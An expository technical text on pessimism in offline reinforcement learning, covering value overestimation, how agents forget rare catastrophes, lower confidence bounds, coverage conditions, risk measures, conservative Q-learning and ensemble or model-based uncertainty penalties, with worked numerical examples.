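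$$e(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big[p(s' \mid s,a) - p_D(s' \mid s,a)\big]\big(r + \gamma V_D(s')\big) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, e(s',a')$$

Here $p$ is the true probability of each next state, $p_D$ is its frequency in the data, and $V_D$ is the state value computed from the data. The first sum is the error at this step, and the second is the error carried over from the next step. In the log without crashes, a crash has a true probability of 1% but a recorded frequency of zero. If the episode ends after the bend, the first sum is 0.01 × (−1,000) − 0.01 × 1, or about −10, which is the overestimate found earlier.

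Fujimoto and colleagues then tested how much damage such errors do in deep reinforcement learning. They used an algorithm with two neural networks, a critic that estimates Q-values and an actor that shifts the policy toward actions the critic rates highly. The task was to control a simulated hopping robot, and the offline learner never acted in the simulation during training. It learned from three kinds of data, each about a million steps long:

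- "Final buffer" was the whole experience of another agent, which had added a lot of random noise to its actions for variety.
- "Concurrent" was the experience of another agent that trained at the same time, with both agents learning from the same records.
- "Imitation" came from an expert agent that had already finished training.

In all three experiments, the offline learner performed much worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, so a shortage of data can't explain the gap. The agent that collected the data could try the actions it overrated and correct its estimates. In the imitation experiment, the learner quickly moved away from the expert's actions toward others that it overrated, and the data contained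 nothing to correct those estimates.

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar failure on Atari games, where the agent picks from a short list of actions. Standard algorithms did worse than both the policy that collected the data and a deep Q-network that could play the games itself. Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy kept the learner's actions close to those in the data. Its value estimates were stable, and it matched or beat the data-collecting policy in every task. This supports their explanation, but the remedy also gave more weight to the lower of two networks' estimates, so the restriction on actions may not account for all of the improvement.

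Even an agent that keeps collecting data can have this problem for a long time. In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated dog to walk and held back 5% of its experience for testing. The critic's error was larger on the held-back records than on the training data, and larger still when the researchers returned the simulator to the held-back states and let the current policy choose the action. Overestimation grew when the agent made more updates for each new record, and severe early overestimates took a long time to fade. The researchers compare policy improvement to an adversarial search for overestimated values, since each update shifts the policy toward actions with higher estimates.

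The typical symptom is a value estimate that keeps rising while the rewards do not. If the agent can act safely, a direct test is to run the policy several times from a given state and compare the average return with the estimate. Nauman and colleagues did this with five runs at a time. Impossible values are a warning even without such runs. For example, if no reward exceeds 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, no correct value can exceed 100.

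### Forgetting the fall

An agent may fall, learn to avoid the edge, and later fall again. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, built a small game called Adventure Seeker to demonstrate this. A player stands on a hill that slopes upward to the right. The player's position $s$ is a number between 0 and 1, and each episode starts at a random position between 0.25 and 0.75. On every turn the player moves left ($a = -1$) or right ($a = +1$), and the position changes to

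$$s' = s + 0.01\,a + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The reward on each turn is $s$, so it pays to be high on the hill. If the position goes above 1 or below 0, the player falls and the episode ends.

A player who starts in the middle and always moves right falls after about 50 turns, with a total reward of roughly 38. A player who stays around 0.9 earns that much every 42 turns and can go on almost indefinitely. At 0.99, a move to the right leads to a fall half the time, and a move to the left only about 2% of the time. The best policy is therefore to move right below some threshold and left above it.

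A deep Q-network learned a good policy quickly and avoided the fall. As training continued, it began moving right from every position and fell again. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the network training on samples from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. Once the agent avoids the edge, new transitions contain no falls, and the old falls eventually drop out of the buffer.

A buffer that keeps everything only slows the process. Suppose 100 of its first 100,000 transitions are falls, and the agent then stops falling. After ten million transitions, only one in 100,000 is a fall, and a training batch of 32 will include one about once in 3,000 batches. As the network adjusts its parameters to fit the common states, its estimates near the edge change too. The other transitions show reward rising with height, so the estimates become like those of an agent that has never fallen.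 A table of values would not have this problem, because updating one entry does not change the others.

Lipton and colleagues' remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability $F(s)$ that a state will soon lead to a catastrophe. After each fall, the agent puts the last few states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. The number of states that count as dangerous is the fear radius. The fear model trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, and the agent never discards the dangerous ones, so they remain half of the training data however rare falls become. The Q-learning target then includes a penalty:

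$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

The fear factor $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, which the agent phases in. For Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 5 and $\lambda = 40$. All agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs.

They found similar behaviour in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. An ordinary deep Q-network kept dropping the pole or leaving the track at a constant rate. Agents with a fear model did much better, but only reliably with a wider radius of 20. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others failed often. In the bad runs, the fear model reacted only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole.

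Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games with a radius of 5 and a factor of 0.5, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. In *Asteroids*, the agent with the fear model earned more reward and lost fewer lives. In *Seaquest*, it earned more reward but lost lives at about the same rate. In *Freeway*, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the ordinary agent earned nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with the fear model learned to cross. The *Freeway* result is evidence that the penalty speeds up learning, but it provides little evidence about forgetting, because the ordinary agent had never learned to cross.

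Lipton and colleagues tried the seemingly simpler solution of replaying the recorded falls more often, and found no improvement over the ordinary network. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) warns that a related technique, replaying the transitions with the largest errors more often, makes overestimation worse if those errors come from targets that are too high. This doesn't explain the failure with recorded falls, since the target for a fall is an observed reward and contains no estimate. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent also needs a warning in the states before the fall.

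The penalty could make the agent avoid good states, so they also derived a limit on the loss. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward of a policy, with every reward between 0 and 1. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy without the penalty and $\tilde\pi$ the best policy with it. If $\pi^*$ spends at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of its time in the danger zone, then

$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge J(\pi^*) - \lambda\epsilon$$

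The penalty lowers the score of $\pi^*$ by at most $\lambda\epsilon$. Under the penalty, $\tilde\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$, and removing the penalty can only raise the score of $\tilde\pi$. With a fear factor of $\lambda = 40$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the agent therefore loses at most 0.04 per turn compared with $\pi^*$. This bound assumes a perfect fear model, but a second theorem shows that the loss from an imperfect one shrinks as its training data grow.

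The weak point is the assumption that the best policy rarely enters the danger zone. Lipton and colleagues mention a robot barber that earns more for a closer shave, and its best policy would keep the blade very near the skin. If such a policy spent a tenth of its time in the danger zone, the bound with a fear factor of 40 would allow a loss of 4 per turn. No turn can earn more than 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing. A smaller fear factor would tighten the bound but give the agent less reason to avoid the danger zone.

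### Does a deep drop protect the agent?

An agent should hardly ever mistake a disaster for a good option if the random errors in its estimates are much smaller than the gap in value between the two. But this holds only if the estimates reflect the drop in value.

In the straight-line example, changing the payoff at 1.1 from −20 to −20,000 leaves the prediction at +1.1, because no observation includes the drop. Fifty passes without a crash also give an average reward of 1, however large the penalty for a crash. A large negative reward can delay failures caused by forgetting, but Lipton and colleagues note that it deters a deep Q-network only until the falls disappear from its replay buffer.

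A deep drop helps against smoothing, provided the data include some crashes. In the bin where one record in two hundred lies past the edge, raising the crash penalty from 20 to 2,000 lowers the estimate from 0.85 to about −9. The agent then avoids the whole bin, including the safe settings between 0.9 and 1.0, which are worth at most 0.2 more than those in the bin below.

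## Subtracting uncertainty before choosing

A simple pessimistic rule requires the agent to estimate two numbers for each option: its value and the uncertainty of that value. The agent then takes four steps:

1. Estimate the value $\hat v_i$ of each option.
2. Estimate how uncertain that value is, for instance by its standard error $\sigma_i$.
3. Subtract a multiple $k$ of the uncertainty, which gives $\hat v_i - k\sigma_i$.
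4. Choose the option with the highest result.

The result is a lower confidence bound. If the errors are normally distributed, an option's true value lies above its bound about 84% of the time at $k=1$ and 98% at $k=2$. Unlike shrinkage, the rule needs no prior for the true values.

In the twenty-action example, ten reliable actions are worth 1 (standard error 0.1) and ten unreliable ones are worth −2 (standard error 2). At $k=1$, the highest lower bound among the reliable actions averages 1.15 − 0.1 = 1.05. To beat it, an unreliable action needs an estimate above 3.05, which is 2.53 standard errors above its true value. Each unreliable action has about a 0.6% chance of this, and the chance that at least one of the ten does it is about 6%. At $k=2$, the estimate must exceed 4.95, and the chance that at least one does falls to 0.25%, compared with 45% without a penalty.

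The penalty also makes the agent miss good options. Suppose one of the unreliable actions is really worth 3, with the same standard error of 2. At $k=2$ its lower bound averages −1, and the agent picks it only about 16% of the time.

| $k$ | Chance of a bad choice | Average true value of the choice | Chance of choosing the action worth 3, if there is one | Average true value in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
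| 0 | 45% | −0.3 | 76% | 2.1 |
| 1 | 6% | 0.8 | 48% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.99 | 16% | 1.3 |

The best $k$ therefore depends on how often unfamiliar options turn out to be good and how bad the rest are. If the bad actions were worth −100 with a standard error of 50, an agent with $k=1$ would choose one only 1.3% of the time, but its average result would be −0.3. At $k=2$ the average would be 0.97.

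### Why one well-known option is enough

Suppose every option's true value lies within a distance $b$ of its estimate, where $b$ is the penalty for that option. Let $\hat x$ be the option with the highest lower bound and $x$ any other option. Then

$$v(x) \;\le\; \hat v(x) + b(x) \;=\; \big[\hat v(x) - b(x)\big] + 2b(x) \;\le\; \big[\hat v(\hat x) - b(\hat x)\big] + 2b(x) \;\le\; v(\hat x) + 2b(x)$$

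The middle inequality holds because $\hat x$ has the highest bound, and the outer two hold because the true values lie within their intervals. The agent therefore loses at most $2b(x)$ by choosing $\hat x$ instead of $x$. This limit doesn't depend on the penalties of the other options, so the agent can know almost nothing about them and still choose an option nearly as good as the best one it knows well.

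In the original twenty-action example, an interval of two standard errors on each side contains the true value of any one action about 95% of the time, but all twenty intervals contain their true values only 39% of the time. Widening the intervals to three standard errors raises this joint probability to 95%. The penalty for a reliable action is then 0.3, and the limit on the loss is 0.6. If one action were worth 3 with a standard error of 2, the limit on the loss relative to that action would be 12, so the theorem would not guarantee that the agent finds it.

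The penalty must differ between options. Buckman and colleagues point out that subtracting the same large constant from every estimate also produces valid lower bounds, but leaves the choice unchanged.

They illustrate the benefit of a varying penalty with a choice among 1,000 actions that each give a reward of 0 or 1. One action gives 1 with probability 0.99, and the dataset contains 10,000 trials of it. The other 999 give 1 with probability 0.01, and the dataset contains one trial of each. At least one of those single trials almost certainly gave 1, so that action has a perfect average. The good action almost certainly gave 0 at least once in 10,000 trials, so an agent that picks the highest average nearly always picks a bad action.

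Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use a penalty that suits this case. For rewards between 0 and 1, $A$ actions and $n$ trials of the action in question, it is

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2A/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability that some interval misses its true value. With $\delta = 0.01$, the penalty is about 0.025 for the good action and 2.5 for each of the others. The good action's bound is then about 0.965, while a bad action with a perfect average gets about −1.5.

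More data of the same kind doesn't help an agent that chooses without subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset with two actions worth 1 and 0, where each recorded reward has normal noise with standard deviation 1. The worse action was tried only once, and all other records are trials of the better one. Even with a million records, that single trial has about a 16% chance of showing a reward above 1, and the agent then chooses the worse action.

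### Penalising every step

When one decision leads to others, a penalty on the final comparison alone is not enough, because bootstrapping would already have carried overestimates from later states into earlier ones. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, therefore subtract a penalty at every step. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last of $H$ steps and works backward. At step $h$ it computes

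$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat p_h(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s') - \Gamma_h(s,a), \qquad \hat V_h(s) = \max_a \hat Q_h(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r_h$ is the estimated reward and $\hat p_h$ the estimated probability of each next state. $\hat V_{h+1}$ is the value the algorithm has just computed for the following step. It already includes the penalties for all later steps, so the new penalty $\Gamma_h$ only has to cover the error made at this step. Jin and colleagues call the penalty valid if, with probability at least $1-\xi$, it exceeds that error for every state, action and step at once.

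Suppose a driver can approach a bend at a moderate or a high speed. The estimated reward is 0.3 for the moderate approach and 0.4 for the fast one, and the data cover both well, so each has an uncertainty penalty of only 0.02. After the moderate approach, the bend itself has an estimated value of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05. After the fast approach, its estimated value is 0.95, but the penalty is 0.8 because few drivers in the data took the bend that way. Without penalties, the fast approach scores 1.35 and the moderate one 0.9. With penalties, the fast approach scores (0.4 − 0.02) + (0.95 − 0.8) = 0.53 and the moderate one (0.3 − 0.02) + (0.6 − 0.05) = 0.83. The driver therefore slows down before the bend because of uncertainty about taking the bend itself at high speed.

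Jin and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the algorithm also raises any negative estimate to 0 and lowers any estimate that exceeds the number of steps left. A designer who gives a crash a reward of −1,000 must change these limits or rescale the rewards, because otherwise the algorithm would raise the value of a recorded crash to 0.

If the penalties are valid, the policy $\hat\pi$ that the algorithm produces satisfies

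$$V^*(s) - V^{\hat\pi}(s) \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

where $V^*$ is the value of the best policy $\pi^*$, and the average on the right is over the states and actions that $\pi^*$ would visit. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the discounted version, which multiplies the penalty $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$.

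The proof bounds the regret using $\iota$, the correct backup minus the algorithm's estimate, which is negative when the estimate is too high. For a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate, the regret is at most the sum of $\iota$ along the best policy's path minus the sum along the learned policy's path. Without a penalty, the second sum can be negative and so raise the bound, because the policy and the errors come from the same data and the policy tends to reach states where the estimates are too high. Jin and colleagues call this dependence spurious correlation. A valid penalty $\Gamma$ keeps $\iota$ between 0 and $2\Gamma$ everywhere. Subtracting the second sum can then only lower the bound, so the regret is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path.

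### Covering one policy or all of them

The guarantee depends on how well the data cover one policy, which Rashidinejad and colleagues measure by

$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps weighted less, and $\mu(s,a)$ is that pair's share of the data. Single-policy coverage requires this ratio to be finite for one good policy, usually the best one, whose ratio is written $C^*$. Earlier theory often required a limit on the ratio that held for every policy. In the example with 1,000 actions, $C^*$ is about 1.1, while the ratio for any of the bad actions is about 11,000.

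A log of competent driving can meet the single-policy requirement without containing any skids, but it can't meet the all-policy one, since some policies drive off the road at every bend. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that the lower-bound rule competes with any policy that the data cover. If the data miss the best line through the bend, the guarantee still applies relative to the best line they cover.

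Comparing states and actions requires much less data than comparing whole sequences. Jiang and Xie consider a task with one state, two actions and data from a policy that picks between the actions at random. A policy that always takes the same action has a coverage ratio of 2, but over fifty steps only one sequence in $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, would match that policy exactly. Methods that reweight whole sequences therefore need a dataset that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though a moderate number of records covers both actions well.

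Buckman and colleagues show how the requirement changes as the agent becomes more pessimistic. Let $\mu^\pi$ now stand for a limit on the error in policy $\pi$'s value estimate that holds with high probability. Applied to an agent without a penalty, their general limit on regret becomes their Theorem 2:

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \inf_\pi \big([v^* - v^\pi] + \mu^\pi\big) + \sup_\pi \mu^\pi$$

The supremum covers every policy. Theorem 3 applies to an agent that subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of the full penalty, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1:

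$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \inf_\pi \big([v^* - v^\pi] + (1+\alpha)\,\mu^\pi\big) + (1-\alpha)\sup_\pi \mu^\pi$$

In the twenty-action example, with intervals of three standard errors, $\mu$ is 0.3 for reliable actions and 6 for unreliable ones. The limit on the loss is 6.3 without a penalty, 3.45 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.6 at $\alpha = 1$. No choice in this example can lose more than 3, so the limit of 3.45 provides no useful guarantee. The half-sized penalty corresponds to $k=1.5$, between two rows of the table above, and would still work well on average.

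The limit in Theorem 3 never rises as $\alpha$ grows, but Buckman and colleagues write that the best $\alpha$ generally lies between the extremes. Both can be true because a worst-case limit doesn't reflect the good actions that a fully pessimistic agent passes over in more favourable cases.

They tested the theory on an 8×8 grid with random rewards, averaging over 1,000 trials, and the results broadly matched their predictions. The unpenalised agent did poorly when the data came from a nearly deterministic policy, even a very good one, and better when the data were more varied. An agent that penalised uncertainty did well in both cases. They also tested an agent penalised for departing from the policy that produced the data. This penalty doesn't shrink as data accumulate, so the agent may never reach the best policy.

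Theory has since established how much data pessimism needs when the agent can store a separate value for each of $S$ states. According to Chen and colleagues, a pessimistic algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's value if the number of records is of the order of

$$\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do substantially better in the worst case. The algorithm doesn't need to know $C^*$. The 2021 analysis by Rashidinejad and colleagues had $(1-\gamma)^5$ in the denominator, which is 10,000 times as many records at $\gamma = 0.99$. Much of the improvement came from a penalty that uses the variance of the next state's value instead of only its range, and from using the whole dataset at every step of the calculation.

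Choosing by lower bounds is not always the best use of the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues study a single choice in which the best action makes up more than half of the records. The expected loss from copying the most common action then falls exponentially with the number of records, whereas the pessimistic rule's guaranteed limit on loss falls only with the square root of that number. With two thirds of 100 records on the best action, the expected loss from copying is at most about 0.003 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. But copying fails completely if the best action has less than half the records, and no single setting of the penalty is optimal in both situations. With several states that each call for their own choice, however, the pessimistic rule is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

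### If the penalty is too small

All these guarantees assume that the intervals contain the true values. If the agent in the twenty-action example believed the unreliable estimates had a standard error of 0.5 instead of 2, at $k=2$ it would choose a bad action about 22% of the time instead of 0.25%. If it believed all twenty estimates were equally reliable, the penalties would cancel out and the figure would return to 45%.

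Near a catastrophic boundary, an ordinary standard error can be much too small. The earlier log records fifty safe passes at a speed where one pass in a hundred ends in a crash worth −1,000. All fifty rewards are 1, so their sample standard deviation is zero, and so is the penalty for any $k$. The bound is therefore 1, although the true value is about −9.

A valid bound has to allow for outcomes that the log doesn't contain. After fifty safe passes, the crash probability could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, which gives a lower bound of about −57. The bound would rise above zero only after about 3,000 safe passes. For this reason, the variance-based penalty described by Chen and colleagues includes a second term that depends on the range of possible values divided by the number of records. This term remains positive when the observed variance is zero. But the designer has to supply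 the range, which means knowing how bad a crash could be.

The model must also be able to represent the drop. For problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues use the penalty

$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\,\phi(s,a)}$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ is the list of features, $\Lambda_h$ summarises the features in the data and $\beta$ sets the scale. The penalty is large for combinations of features that the data rarely contain. If the truth is linear, it is valid. If reward rises in a straight line up to an edge and then collapses, observations from the safe side make the penalty shrink on both sides, because a straight line is determined everywhere by its slope and height. This is why a lower confidence bound failed earlier for the line fitted to settings below 0.9.

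Steier warns that applying the linear guarantees to arbitrary neural-network features can produce misleading confidence, and says that learning with a wrong model is still poorly understood. He recommends checking the model's errors on held-out data. Errors that grow with the number of remaining steps are a sign of a wrong model. This test can't reveal a drop in a region without data.

The data must also come from the environment in which the agent will act. A driving log from dry roads can give narrow intervals that are valid on dry roads but wrong in the rain. Even with valid intervals, the guarantee holds only with probability $1-\xi$ and does not limit the loss in the remaining cases.

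A larger penalty protects against some of these errors, but it also keeps some good policies from being chosen. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022) found in a small example that pessimistic value iteration was highly sensitive to the constant that scales its penalty, so a designer can't safely leave it at an arbitrary default.

### Ignorance and known risk

Pessimism about values differs from risk aversion. Buckman and colleagues note that subtracting the uncertainty penalty is equivalent to planning for the worst environment that is plausible given the data. Within that environment, the agent still maximises average reward, so it values a gamble with known odds the same as a guaranteed payment equal to the gamble's average payoff.

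Suppose drivers have taken a bend at high speed so often that the crash probability is known to be one in 10,000. If a safe pass earns 1 and a crash earns −1,000, the higher speed earns 0.90 on average, while a slower speed always earns 0.85. The penalty for ignorance is close to zero, so a pessimistic agent chooses the higher speed. An agent that judges each speed by the average of its worst 1% of outcomes scores the higher speed at about −9 and chooses the slower one, and more data would not change that preference.

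Conditional value at risk is the average of the worst share of outcomes. Other risk measures combine the average with the variance or otherwise give low rewards more weight. These measures reflect how much the designer dislikes bad luck, but the designer still has to estimate their values, and a policy can look safe because its bad outcomes are missing from the data.

*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) addresses this by putting a lower bound on the risk measure itself. The paper studies one-step decisions, such as choosing a treatment from a patient's characteristics, with rewards in a known range and a log of decisions made by an old policy with known action probabilities. The method estimates the whole distribution of rewards for each candidate policy. If the old policy gave a certain kind of patient the candidate's treatment one time in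 four, each such record counts four times. For patients to whom the old policy never gave that treatment, the method assigns the lowest possible reward.

Let $\hat F(t)$ be the estimated probability that the reward is at most $t$, and let $e$ be a limit on the error of $\hat F$ at any $t$. For many risk measures $\rho$, an error of $e$ in the distribution changes the measure by at most $L\,e$, where $L$ is a constant that depends on the measure. The lower bound is then

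$$\rho(\hat F) - L\,e$$

and the method chooses the policy for which this is highest. Wan and colleagues prove that the loss relative to the best policy shrinks with the square root of the number of records, provided that the old policy sometimes took the best policy's actions. Other policies need no such coverage, just as when the goal is the average reward.

They conclude that the loss shrinks at the same rate for general risk measures as for the average. The constant $L$ can still be large for a rare catastrophe. For rewards between 0 and 1, $L$ is 1 for the average, 10 for the worst 10% of outcomes and 100 for the worst 1%. The penalty is $L$ times $e$, so if $e$ is 0.02, the penalties are 0.02, 0.2 and 2, and the last exceeds the whole range of rewards. Even with records from the candidate policy itself, a standard 95% bound needs about 4,600 of them to bring $e$ down to 0.02. Reducing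 the penalty for the worst 1% to 0.2 takes a hundred times as many.

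## Estimating uncertainty with neural networks

In a table of values, the number of records behind each entry is a natural measure of uncertainty, and a linear model has a formula for its standard error. A neural network has neither, and it returns a value for every input without indicating whether thousands of records support it or none. Buckman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the right way to compute epistemic uncertainty for a network was still an open question.

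Designers therefore use substitutes. Some keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, or lower the estimated values of unrecorded actions. Others train several networks and use the differences between their outputs to measure uncertainty, or learn a model of the environment and penalise its least reliable predictions.

### Staying close to the recorded behaviour

A behaviour constraint penalises a policy for choosing actions with different probabilities from those in the data. In Buckman and colleagues' version, the value of a state under policy $\pi$ is

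$$v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r_D(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p_D(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big] - \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{TV}_s(\pi,\pi_D)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $r_D$ and $p_D$ are the average rewards and transition frequencies in the data, $\pi_D$ is the recorded policy, and $\alpha$ sets the amount of pessimism. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. If drivers in the data brake on 90% of their visits to a state and the new policy always brakes there, the distance is 0.1.

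Buckman and colleagues derive this formula from an ordinary uncertainty penalty. They split the uncertainty of the new policy's value into the uncertainty of the recorded policy's value and a part that comes from the difference between the two policies. The first part is the same for every policy the agent considers, so they drop it. In the second part, they replace the uncertainty of each action with the largest possible error, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$ for rewards between 0 and 1, so the penalty varies only with the distance between the policies.

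A behaviour constraint is therefore an uncertainty penalty that assumes complete ignorance about every action. An action that makes up 1% of the records in a state gets the same penalty whether the data contain one trial of it or ten thousand. Buckman and colleagues conclude that a penalty based on a tighter uncertainty bound is always at least as good, if the bound can be computed.

At full strength, the constraint makes the agent imitate the data exactly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, moving a share $p$ of the probability to another action gains at most $100p$ and incurs a penalty of $10{,}000\,\alpha p$, so the agent still imitates the data whenever $\alpha$ is 0.01 or more. With a smaller $\alpha$, the agent keeps the recorded probability of every action whose estimated value is within $\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the highest, and moves the rest to the action with the highest estimate.

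This rule can protect an agent from a false extrapolation. The straight line fitted earlier to settings up to 0.9 gives the disastrous setting of 1.1 a value only 0.2 above that of the best recorded one, so any threshold above 0.2 keeps the agent among the recorded settings. But the rule also preserves mistakes in the recorded behavior. If 1% of the recorded drivers took the bend at a disastrous speed, the agent will do so 1% of the time unless the estimated loss exceeds the threshold. The rule also penalizes braking harder than the recorded drivers as much as accelerating harder.

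In Buckman and colleagues' gridworld, the constrained agent did somewhat better than plain imitation. But as the dataset grew to 200,000 transitions, its performance levelled off below the optimum, while the agent with an uncertainty penalty came close to it.

They then trained neural networks on four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with 500,000 transitions per dataset and three runs per setting. The agent trained without a penalty did well on random data but poorly on data from a near-optimal policy. The constrained agent copied the near-optimal policy and improved a little on more varied data.

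The exception was *Freeway*, where the constrained agent barely improved on imitation, although the unpenalised agent was near-optimal when the data came from a moderately random policy. The data were clearly good enough to learn from, so the constraint probably held the agent back. Buckman and colleagues had tuned their settings only on *Breakout*, and a weaker constraint might have worked in *Freeway*. But they point out that finding it would require testing policies in the environment, which offline learning does not allow.

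Buckman and colleagues had no uncertainty estimate for neural networks and ran only the behaviour constraint on MinAtar, so these runs don't test whether an uncertainty penalty works better than the constraint in networks.

### Lowering the values of unrecorded actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave the policy free and change the value estimates instead. One version of their method, known as CQL, trains the network to minimise

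$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_D}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a,r,s'}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

The last term is the usual squared difference between the estimate and its target $y$. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum over actions. Suppose a state has two actions, with estimates of 5 and 7, and only the first appears in the data. The logarithm is 7.13, so the first bracket is 2.13. Training reduces this bracket by lowering the estimate of 7 and raising the estimate of 5, until further changes would increase the squared-error term enough to offset the reduction.

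The size of the correction is easiest to see in a table of values, using a version of the method that lowers the actions of a given policy $\pi$. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_D(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

If the policy always takes an action that makes up 1% of the records, the action's estimated value falls by $99\alpha$ at that step. The estimate for an action the policy never takes rises by $\alpha$, so some individual estimates can be too high. But Kumar and colleagues prove that the average over the policy's actions is no higher than the true value if $\alpha$ is large enough. They also prove that the $\alpha$ required shrinks as the data grow. For a given $\alpha$, the correction depends on an action's share of the records, not on the number of records. Buckman and colleagues therefore class CQL with the behaviour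 constraints.

CQL is useful near an edge because it lowers its value estimates most for the highest-rated actions. If a network extends a rising trend in value past the edge, those are the actions farthest beyond it. Kumar and colleagues reported that CQL's final returns were two to five times those of earlier methods on many benchmark tasks.

CQL protects only in states that appear in the data, and Kumar and colleagues note that the policy may still encounter unfamiliar states when it acts. If a gust pushes the car off the recorded line, the car enters states where CQL has not lowered the values. CQL also gives no protection against lucky data. If the data contain fifty passes without a crash at a speed that causes a crash one time in a hundred, the extra term tends to raise the value of that speed because it is a recorded action.

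### Comparing several networks

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately, usually from different random starting parameters. With $N$ critics, the agent can use the lowest estimate, or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation $\sigma$ across the critics:

$$\min_j Q_j(s,a) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \bar Q(s,a) - k\,\sigma(s,a)$$

Both methods treat a value as uncertain if it depends heavily on a network's random initialization. Upadhyay (2026) relates the two in *UNIQ*. If the critics' estimates are independent and normally distributed, the lowest is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean for two critics, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. The first two figures match the disappointment from choosing the highest of two or ten noisy options. The optimizer's curse now helps the agent, because the agent uses the lowest estimate of a single action's value.

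For two critics, the lower estimate is the mean minus half the difference. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* builds its lower bound this way. Training then evaluates the next state at an action shifted slightly in the direction that raises this bound, and the shift shrinks to zero as training proceeds. Two estimates are a weak basis for a penalty because they can agree by chance. Even if both are very noisy, they fall within a tenth of a standard deviation of each other about 6% of the time, and an agent that searches many actions will find such cases.

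Gao and colleagues avoid the extra computation of an ensemble by training each critic to output both a mean and a standard deviation for the return. They then subtract a random multiple of that standard deviation. But returns also vary by chance, so this can penalize a familiar action with variable returns as well as an unfamiliar action. The method also gives less weight to records with high uncertainty, which reduces the influence of noisy targets but could also reduce the influence of a rare recorded crash.

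They warn that excessive pessimism can make the agent reject the better of two actions, but their numerical example doesn't demonstrate this. The actions are worth 1 and 2, and after errors and penalties they score 1.0 and 1.6, so the agent still chooses the better one. The better action's penalty would have to exceed 1.1 to reverse the choice, but in the example it is 0.5.

### Penalties inside a learned model

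Another group of methods trains networks to predict the next state, then lets the agent practise on imagined transitions. *MOPO* (2020) reduces the reward of each imagined transition by a multiple of the model's uncertainty $u$:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

If $u$ does bound the model's error, the resulting policy is about as good as any policy that visits only states where $u$ is small.

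*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that methods of this type typically use ensemble disagreement as $u$. But according to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original experiments tried only an aleatoric measure. Each network in the ensemble predicts a range of next states, and $u$ is the largest standard deviation among these predictions. This measure penalises random variation such as gusts, even on a well-known road, and it can fail to detect the model's ignorance when every network predicts the same wrong outcome with little spread.

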